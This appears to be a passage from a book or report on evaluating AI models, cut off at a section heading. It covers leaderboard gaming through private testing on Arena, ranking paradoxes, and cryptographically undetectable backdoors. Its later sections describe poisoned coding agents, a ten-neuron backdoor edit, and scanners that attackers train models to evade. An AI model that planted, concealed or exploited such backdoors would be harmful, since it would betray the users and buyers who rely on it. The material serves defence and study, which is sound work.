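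A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points gives a 64 per cent chance, and a lead of 17 points gives 52.4 per cent. Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the predicted odds for A against C are 6 to 1, even if no visitor has compared them. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair.

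Real votes do not always follow this pattern, and a third model can then affect the order of the other two. Suppose 100 visitors compare each pair among A, B and C. A beats B by 52 votes to 48 and beats C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 80 to 20. At the best fit, each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, so when every pair has the same number of votes, the ranking follows total wins. B has 128, A has 112 and C has 60. B leads A by about 39 points, but A would lead B by about 14 if C were absent. Because Arena's ranking of two models can depend on which others are included, Fleisig and colleagues could raise a model's simulated rank by adding copies of another.

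The scores also depend on three requirements listed by the auditors: the votes on each model must be a fair sample, the kinds of question must stay the same, and the comparisons must link all the models. The last requirement means that, however one divides the models into two groups, each group needs at least one win against the other, or the best fit does not exist. Private testing affects the first requirement, because a developer who publishes only its best result is not publishing a fair sample.

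How much this matters depends on the noise in a score. Against opponents of equal strength, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Newer models commonly have a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 20 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10 points and roughly 1,200 votes.

### Who tested privately

The auditors assembled about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so they also collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

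These counts are approximate. A model's answers about its own origin can be wrong, and the auditors could not identify 14 of the private models. Several others gave answers identifying them as ChatGPT, but the auditors attributed them to Arena's own researchers because of their code names. For some of the variants the auditors attributed to Meta, only one or two answers revealed the model's identity. A sample of about 150 comparisons a day would also probably miss variants that Arena showed rarely.

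The more serious charge was that only favoured companies knew they could test this way. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies this, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. LMArena also counted nine unreleased models since January 2025 from Cohere, a developer whose models and data the auditors used. That was two to three times as many as from OpenAI or xAI.

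The Cohere figure is good evidence that Arena did not turn smaller companies away. It is weaker evidence that those companies knew the rules, because Cohere had never tested privately on Arena before, and its four variants on the main leaderboard were part of the audit's experiments. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear about this. Equal permission also helps a university laboratory less if it has only one model to submit.

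The auditors also objected to how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34 per cent of the comparisons the auditors collected, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3 per cent. Each percentage comes from only 100 to 152 comparisons. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

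Arena's practice of retiring models is harder to defend. The auditors counted 205 of the 243 public models as having almost stopped appearing, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of questions, they found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The retired model's results came only from the old questions, which also distorted the scores of the models it had been compared with. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

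### Why the best of several scores is too high

In March 2025 the auditors submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objected that the auditors had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054 (1052 in the audit), plus or minus about 20. LMArena is right that the intervals overlap and the scores are no evidence of a difference in quality. Two identical models with those margins would differ by about 14 points on average, so the gap is about what chance would produce. Arena's published ranks also take the intervals into account, so four models between two scores need not mean a difference of four ranks. But the auditors knew that the copies were identical, and their point was that a developer who sees both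 scores can publish 1069 and discard 1052.

The expected gain is easy to calculate for two variants. Let both have the true score μ, and let their measured scores X₁ and X₂ have independent normal errors with standard error σ. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them:

max(X₁, X₂) = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + |X₁ − X₂|/2.

The average has expected value μ. The difference X₁ − X₂ has standard deviation σ√2, so its expected absolute value is 2σ/√π. Half of that is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. A developer who publishes the higher of two scores therefore overstates the model's score by about 0.56 standard errors on average.

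With N variants, the highest score is below x only if all N scores are. If F(x) is the probability that a single score is below x, the probability for the highest is F(x)ᴺ, and the expected gain is

E[max] − μ = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)ᴺ) dx.

This is positive whenever there is any noise, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. For normally distributed errors, it has the following values.

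| Identical variants | Gain in standard errors | Points, if the 95% interval is ±20 | Points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 | 14 |

The gain grows more slowly as variants are added, so ten variants provide about three quarters of the gain from 27. The gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per variant, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

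LMArena and the auditors disagree less than they seem to about how much private testing boosts a score. LMArena puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The auditors' formula for identical variants gives 17.7 points in the same case, because it uses an approximation, σ√(2 ln N), that is too high when N, the number of variants, is this small. The exact calculation gives 14. A lead of 11 to 14 points raises the chance of winning a vote by about 2 percentage points, which is minor for a user but can be enough to pass several closely ranked models.

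LMArena adds that this error disappears as new visitors vote. That is also right, as long as the developer cannot select among the new votes too. The published variant won partly by luck, but its later votes will on average reflect its true score.

### Differences that fresh votes do not remove

Developers usually submit versions that differ in training data or settings, and some of these really are better than others at winning Arena votes. The auditors tested this with two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1059 and the other 1097, with nine models in between. If the margins of error were similar to those for the smaller model, chance alone would produce a 38-point gap only about 3 per cent of the time. But the auditors describe these as the lowest and highest scores obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

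Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ around the family average, and the measurement error is still σ. Measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the gain from picking the best grows in proportion. On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead is real, and the rest is luck. The auditors consider a case with 50 variants, 3,000 votes each and τ = 20. By the exact calculation, the winner's measured score is about 47 points above the family average. About 43 of those points are real, and the other 4 are noise that fresh votes would be expected to remove.

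The audit counts the whole lead as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, objects that this confuses noise with a real choice between models, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". The note has the better argument for someone choosing a chatbot, since the released variant does win more votes. But it is less convincing if the score is meant to show which company builds better models. In another of the audit's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could try several variants while the rival submitted only one.

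The distinction also explains a discrepancy in the audit's most disputed simulation. The main text reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but an appendix describes the same graph as showing about 50 points from 20. Testing more variants cannot yield a smaller gain if the spread among them is the same. The first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the simulation was probably rerun with a smaller spread and only one passage updated. LMArena pointed out that the spread was chosen arbitrarily, so neither figure measures what happened on Arena. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version mentions neither figure.

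A variant can also be better at winning Arena votes without being better at anything else. Private testing helps a developer find such variants and supplies data for making them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that the top two providers received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. Old questions are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025.

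To estimate the benefit, the auditors trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. The version with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons with a Llama model. The version whose training data was 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent, and the 70 per cent version won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent respectively. The extra Arena data improved the answers to Arena's kind of question but not the MMLU scores.

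The audit's first abstract described this as a gain of up to 112 per cent "on the arena distribution". LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge rather than human votes, so the figure doesn't reliably measure the gain on the live leaderboard. The conference abstract now names ArenaHard. The correction is fair, but it doesn't refute the audit's main point. The audit also reports that ArenaHard results correlate very closely with Arena's own, so some advantage on the live site is likely, though its size is unknown.

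Llama 4 is the clearest actual case. The conference abstract reports that one provider tested 27 variants before making public one that ranked second. According to an Arena statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the version that users could download. The problem here was that the two models differed, rather than luck, so no number of votes on the customised model could have shown how good the downloadable one was.

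### Arena's rules since the audit

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Its *Leaderboard Policy* adopted the same threshold. The rule was weak because a developer could test ten variants without triggering it and still get most of the gain. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena began marking scores as "preliminary" on 18 September 2025 for any model it had tested anonymously before release.

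Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps that label and still lets every provider test several variants, as capacity allows. Arena tests an unreleased model until it has at least 1,000 votes or the provider withdraws it, and then shares the result privately, so providers can still discard results before release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard.

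The label helps readers to the extent that new votes outweigh the old ones. In the earlier case of 27 identical variants with intervals of plus or minus 20 points, the best score is about 20 points too high. That error falls to about 7 points if Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the original 1,200 or so, and disappears if Arena drops the old votes. The policy requires "enough fresh votes" but does not give a number or specify whether the old votes still count.

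A separate rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer may have a model listed up to two weeks before its general release if visitors can already use it on Arena. For these early listings only, the developer must confirm in writing that the listed version is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. For other models, the main protection is that votes after release go to the public version, so a difference should eventually show up in the score.

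The auditors wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants per provider, but the policy of April 2026 does neither. Arena did adopt their recommendation to list retired models publicly. Even publishing only the number of variants would help readers estimate how much of a new score might be luck.

Arena has since extended its testing to agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. The policy that covers them, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows multiple variants and uses the preliminary label. According to the 12 October 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a language model now judges whether failed commands were the agent's own mistakes, replacing a simple set of rules.

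### Rankings that combine many benchmarks

Every Arena vote records which of two answers a visitor prefers. Other leaderboards combine separate tests, or separate measures such as accuracy and speed. Averaging works if the results share a unit, but there is no obvious way to average accuracy with seconds. Many leaderboards therefore use ranks, often as a mean win rate. A model's win rate depends only on its rank and the number of rivals, so averaging win rates puts models in the same order as awarding points by rank, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

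An added model can then reorder the others, as model C did for the five hospitals. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (*Beyond Arrow*, 2026) show how easily this happens with HELM MMLU, which records several measures for 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. For world history, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average position on accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

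Response time accounts for part of this change. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down one place on speed and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. A supplier could exploit them by submitting a fast but poor model, even if every measurement on the leaderboard were accurate.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to study benchmarks with many tasks and described a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tasks rank every model the same way, a new entry cannot reorder the old ones, but the extra tasks add nothing to the ranking. Tasks that disagree provide more information but make it easier for a new entry to change the order.

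Vote'n'Rank, a framework that Rofin and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies eight procedures from voting theory to such benchmarks. A leaderboard can use these procedures instead of the average score, and comparing their results shows how much a model's place depends on the rule. None of them is safe in every case, because Arrow's theorem applies to any procedure that uses only rankings.

Beyond Arrow instead examines when a simple majority of measures is enough. Majority comparisons can form a circle, as in Condorcet's example. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three measures for such circles and found them in 51 of 57 subjects.

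They prove that any one of three conditions makes the majority ranking well behaved. The easiest to picture is *single-peakedness*, which holds if the models can be placed along a line so that each measure ranks them lower as one moves away from its top model in either direction. If the number of measures is odd and there are no ties, the median of these top models beats every other model by majority. Any model to its left ranks below it on every measure whose top model is the median or lies further right, and these measures form a majority. The same argument applies to models on its right. Removing the median model and repeating the argument gives second place, then third, and so on.

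The formal logic example fails this condition because each of the three models comes last on one measure, and a model in the middle of a line can never come last. A second condition, *group separability*, requires that any set of models can be split into two groups so that every measure ranks all of one group above all of the other, though the measures may disagree about which group is higher. The third condition limits how far the measures' rankings may stray.

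Single-peakedness is common enough to be useful, but a leaderboard has to check for it. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and it held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them, or about 41 per cent. A new model can also create a circle, as model k did for the hospitals, so the leaderboard has to repeat the check after each submission.

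## Trained models supplied with hidden backdoors

Ordinary test inputs almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so more testing does far less to expose a backdoor than more votes eventually do to correct an Arena score that was too high by luck.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on applications the bank has held back for testing. But the firm has built in a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants. Goldwasser's group proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can hide such a backdoor from every practical test.

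### Why random testing is weak

If a backdoor fires on a share p of ordinary inputs, the chance that N random tests include at least one such input is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a billion and N is one million, this chance is about 0.1 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take about three billion tests, and the buyer would notice a fault only by knowing the right answer to each one. The supplier can make the trigger rarer with almost no extra effort. If setting it off by accident requires guessing a 128-bit key, p falls to about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and random testing has practically no chance of finding it.

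A backdoor that raises the model's error rate by at most one in a billion can still work whenever the attacker wants, because someone who knows the trigger can put it in every loan application instead of waiting for it to appear by chance.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to slightly change any input so that the model classifies it the opposite way. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, so an extremely long search might still tell them apart.

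The strength of this guarantee depends on the tester's access to the model. A tester with *query access*, also called black-box access, can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside the model. A tester with *white-box access* has a complete description of the model, including its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes.

The supplier can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor from a tester who can query the model. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. The proof assumes only that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and it works for any model.

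With this construction, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even by studying the weights. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. But an inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, since the construction does not disguise it. The inspector would then know that the model has a backdoor but would not be able to trigger it.

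Hiding the backdoor from an inspector with the weights is harder, and the proofs cover only two families of model. Both are networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed, while training sets the output weights. In the *random Fourier features* family, the model's decision is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training chooses the wᵢ. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. They still look random, but they conceal a secret direction. A small step in that direction moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and so does the decision.

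Anyone who could tell these numbers from random ones drawn honestly could also solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. The other family uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Its proof depends on the hardness of *sparse principal component analysis*, the problem of finding a few variables that share an unusual pattern of variation in noisy data.

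| Construction | Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

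The white-box constructions are also easier to copy. For random Fourier features, the attacker adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key.

Goldwasser's group calls its white-box result a proof of concept. Unless the cryptographic assumptions are false, the theorem shows that no inspection method can be reliable for every kind of model. Whether a large language model can contain a backdoor invisible in its weights remains unproven, because most modern networks have many layers, training adjusts all of them, and the group leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive full training.

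### Repairs that a supplier can anticipate

A buyer who can't find a backdoor might try to remove it with further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can guard against this too. The supplier can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then leaves the network unchanged. A buyer would probably be suspicious if training had no effect, but less extreme backdoors also survive training. According to Microsoft, researchers at Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models.

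A buyer can also try to disable a backdoor by running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. But a supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that requires a larger change. If the buyer then adds more noise, the model becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs.

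The buyer could also demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. That would not expose the random Fourier features backdoor, because the supplier did run the algorithm. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, or the buyer would have to provide them. Even then, the proof only helps a buyer who knows how to train the model and is paying for computing power, because a buyer who is paying for the supplier's expertise has no agreed algorithm to check.

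### Verifying that a model is close to the best available

Instead of checking how the supplier trained a model, a buyer can check how good the result is. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied whether this can take much less data than training the model again. Let H be a class of hypotheses, L(h) the risk of the supplied hypothesis h, and L(H) the lowest risk achievable in the class. The buyer wants to accept h only if

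L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The buyer and supplier exchange messages, and the buyer then accepts or rejects. An honest supplier must succeed with high probability, and a dishonest one must have little chance of getting a worse hypothesis accepted, however much computing power it has.

Estimating L(h) takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples, however complicated the model is. This is enough if the buyer knows that some hypothesis in the class makes almost no errors. Otherwise the buyer must also estimate L(H), which is harder. A model that misreads 15 per cent of scans could be the best in the class or much worse than the best, and the buyer would normally have to search the whole class to find out.

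The supplier can save the buyer this search with a *certificate of loss*, evidence that every hypothesis in the class makes at least a certain number of errors. In an invented example, every rule in the class calls a growth malignant if its diameter is at or above some cut-off, and the supplier's rule has an error rate of 16 per cent. The supplier points out that 15 per cent of all growths are malignant and smaller than 10 millimetres, while another 15 per cent are benign and larger than 20 millimetres. A rule with a cut-off low enough to catch even one of the small malignant growths misclassifies all the large benign ones, and a rule with any higher cut-off misses all the small malignant ones. Every rule in the class therefore has an error rate of at least 15 per cent, so the supplier's is within one percentage point of the best. The buyer only has to check the two percentages on a modest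 random sample.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules with d separate cut-offs, each for its own range of inputs. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples at least proportional to d. If the buyer will accept a risk of up to 2L(H) + ε, verifying one takes only about √d examples, apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, √d is 100. Verification needs fewer examples because the buyer tests whether the overall pattern of errors matches the supplier's claims, rather than estimating each of the d error rates separately.

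Verification can also let the buyer use data that is easier to obtain. For one broad class, which includes decision trees, the supplier needs to choose inputs and obtain their labels, while the buyer needs only random labelled examples. The buyer asks the supplier to label particular inputs, including some whose labels it already knows, so it can catch a supplier that lies. But the group also constructed a class for which verification takes about as many examples as learning.

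This kind of proof protects a buyer against a mediocre model presented as the best available, including one that the supplier trained correctly on skewed data. It does not protect against a rare backdoor, because it certifies only average error. The supplier can give an honest proof and still keep the key that activates the backdoor. If the tolerance ε is one percentage point, a backdoor that fires on one input in a billion changes the average error by at most a ten-millionth of ε.

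### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Average accuracy can still be a starting point for removing backdoors. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The approach comes from 1980s work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The three requests are scattered at random, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most about 45 per cent. That is less than half, so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets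 wrong.

The same idea works for a model if the correct labels follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the correct label is close to a linear function of n input variables, and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known convex region. To get a safe label for an input x*, the buyer chooses two random points on a straight line with x*, so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The buyer asks the model to label both points and extends the line through the two answers to estimate the label at x*. The buyer then repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

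The supplier may have corrupted the model at x* and everywhere near it, but the buyer almost never queries the model there. Averaging over noisy copies of x* lacks this protection, because all the copies lie in the region the supplier may have corrupted.

The number of labelled examples needed to learn a linear rule from scratch grows in proportion to n. This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n. However, it magnifies errors. In many dimensions, two typical points on the line tend to be close together and far from x*, so a small error in either label tilts the line and produces a large error at x*. To keep the final error to at most δ, the basic method needs a supplied model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, a prediction accurate to within one unit requires a model accurate to within 0.0005 units. If the noise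 in the true labels is harmless and the buyer has some labelled examples, an improved method reduces this error growth somewhat. It also prevents the supplier from pushing the average prediction for any input up or down.

For labels close to a polynomial of degree d, the buyer uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two. The errors then grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, so the method is practical only for low degrees.

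Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method for building a whole new model. It applies when each input is a list of yes-or-no answers, all combinations are equally likely, and the correct labels are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function. Any function of such lists is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of yes answers in a chosen group is odd or even. A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is very small. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few answers are Fourier-heavy.

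The buyer queries the supplied model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from its own labelled data. If the model is accurate enough on average, the queries will reveal every parity that matters, however the supplier has changed the model's outputs on rare inputs. The rebuilt model is therefore practically the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. For some of these functions, this takes much less computation than any known method of learning from random examples alone.

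All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data and its correct labels, but not on the supplier's honesty. The buyer can check the supplied model's average accuracy with a small random sample, but it usually has to assume that the correct labels have the required structure. The group proved that no removal method can work for every distribution of data, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A credit score that adds up a few quantities might come close to the linear case. Tumour diagnoses are not close to a linear function of pixel brightness, and real scans are far from uniformly distributed, so the five hospitals could not rely on these methods. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work for real systems.

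### Poisoned models for coding agents

A backdoor in a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands, can let an attacker take control of the user's computer. In *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published on 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers examined attacks on post-training, the stage at which developers turn a general language model into a useful agent. They warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can both lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. A company is therefore exposed whether it trains its own agent on a purchased dataset or downloads a finished model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) shows that such a backdoor can also enter through web documents, which a later section covers.

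According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker can plant a backdoor in a capable, already trained agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The attack needs no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), so a supplier without the computing power to train a model could still corrupt one.

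The researchers also found that leading AI agents could spot the unusual edits when they examined the weights. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (2026) takes its title from their advice. Companies that install outside software commonly check where it came from and what has changed since the last version. A buyer with a trusted copy of the original model could likewise find a ten-neuron edit by comparing the two files. The edit would be much harder to find if the supplier had also retrained the model for a legitimate purpose, because retraining changes a great many weights at once.

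### Scanning open-weight models

A buyer can examine an open-weight model before using it, and several groups have built scanners for this purpose. The scanners look for traces that practical attacks tend to leave, so they can still be useful despite the impossibility proofs.

The Hacker News (2026) reported in February on a Microsoft scanner that uses three such traces to detect backdoors in language models. A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned training data and may reproduce parts of it, including the trigger. When a trigger is present, the model focuses on it almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Approximate versions of the trigger often work too, which makes the trigger easier to find.

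A backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none. The scanner was less reliable for backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies. It recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six such models. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models now in use.

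AI News adds that the scanner needs the model's weights and its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, so it cannot check a model that customers can use only through the supplier's servers. The scanner also does not repair the model, and the main option after a positive result is to discard it.

Triggers that are not fixed phrases are a more basic problem for the scanner, which assumes that the trigger will appear in text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor that responds to a subject discussed in a particular tone. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor, so a scanner that relies on such texts would have had very little evidence of the trigger.

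Other scanners examine a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models. The detection rule was fixed before these backdoors existed, so it could not have been fitted to them. But it failed on all eight models that the attacker had trained specifically to defeat it. In those models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but another token had the highest score overall. A supplier can therefore use a scanner's published method to train models that evade it.

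Many suppliers distribute *adapters*, small files that modify a base model, instead of whole models. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks adapters for image generators, detected 96.6 per cent of backdoored ones across seven kinds of attack. It also wrongly flagged 11 per cent of clean ones, so most flagged adapters would be clean if backdoors were rare. If one adapter in a hundred had a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 would flag about 97 of the 100 backdoored adapters and about 1,080 clean ones, so only about one flagged adapter in twelve would be backdoored. Reviewers can start with the scanner's five leading candidates for the trigger, which included the true one in 99.4 per cent of cases.

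A buyer can also leave the adapter unchanged and screen inputs as they arrive, as *LoRAScan* (2026) does for language-model adapters. It rejected 98.5 per cent of 12,475 inputs containing triggers, but also 3.4 per cent of an equal number of clean ones. Triggers are very rare in normal use, so almost all the inputs it rejected would be clean, and users would lose about one legitimate request in thirty. That might be acceptable for an agent with access to a company's servers, but probably not for a general chatbot.

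The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs. In models that researchers had backdoored, probes detected almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. Probes have to run whenever the model does, and these results do not guarantee that they would work on a model that a supplier has trained to evade them.

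## Forecasters weighted by their past accuracy

A learner that collects forecasts can keep testing its suppliers, because every event eventually has an outcome, whereas the buyer of a model usually tests it once and then has to rely on it. After each outcome, the learner can give more weight to the forecasters who did well. FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections and sport, combined opinion polls roughly this way and published its ratings of the pollsters. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, point out that a pollster with a low rating can lose future business. Forecasters therefore have a reason to care about their weight, and they can sometimes gain more of it by misreporting what they believe.

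### Multiplicative weights and regret

Suppose K forecasters each report a probability for every one of T events, such as rain on each day of a year. The outcome r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and each forecaster i receives a loss ℓᵢ between 0 and 1. Under the *multiplicative weights update*, every forecaster starts with weight 1, and after each event the learner changes the weights by the rule

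new wᵢ = wᵢ(1 − ηℓᵢ).

The learning rate η, which is at most 1/2, controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. To make its own forecast, the learner either takes the weighted average of the reports or uses the report of one forecaster picked at random, with probability proportional to weight. With η = 0.1, a forecaster whose loss is always 0.2 keeps 98 per cent of their weight after each event, and one whose loss is always 0.8 keeps 92 per cent. After 50 events, the better forecaster has about 24 times the weight of the worse one.

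*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the forecaster who turns out to have been best:

R = Σ (learner's loss) − minᵢ Σ ℓᵢ.

Multiplicative weights keeps regret to the order of √(T ln K), whatever the outcomes and reports are. Regret per event therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, a property called "no regret". The guarantee holds even if most forecasters are dishonest or incompetent, but it compares the learner with the forecasters' *reports*. If the best-informed forecaster misreports their beliefs, the learner may do nearly as well as the reports but much worse than the beliefs would have done.

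### Which losses reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent. If the forecaster reports p and the outcome is r, the *absolute loss* is |p − r| and the *squared loss* is (p − r)².

| Report | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

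A forecaster minimizes its expected absolute loss by claiming certainty, but minimizes its expected squared loss by reporting its true belief. Let b be the probability the forecaster assigns to the event and p the probability it reports. The expected absolute loss is b + p(1 − 2b), which is a straight line in p, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless b is exactly one half. The expected squared loss is (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is lowest at p = b.

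A loss is *proper* if reporting one's true belief always minimises its expected value, and *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well. A proper loss rewritten as a score to maximise is called a *proper scoring rule*. Squared loss and log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome) are both strictly proper.

A proper loss removes only the incentive to misreport that comes from the score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who announce a 25 per cent chance of rain when they believe it is 5 per cent, because people dislike being surprised by rain. A forecaster who cares about the audience's reaction may exaggerate under any scoring rule.

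### When forecasters want more weight

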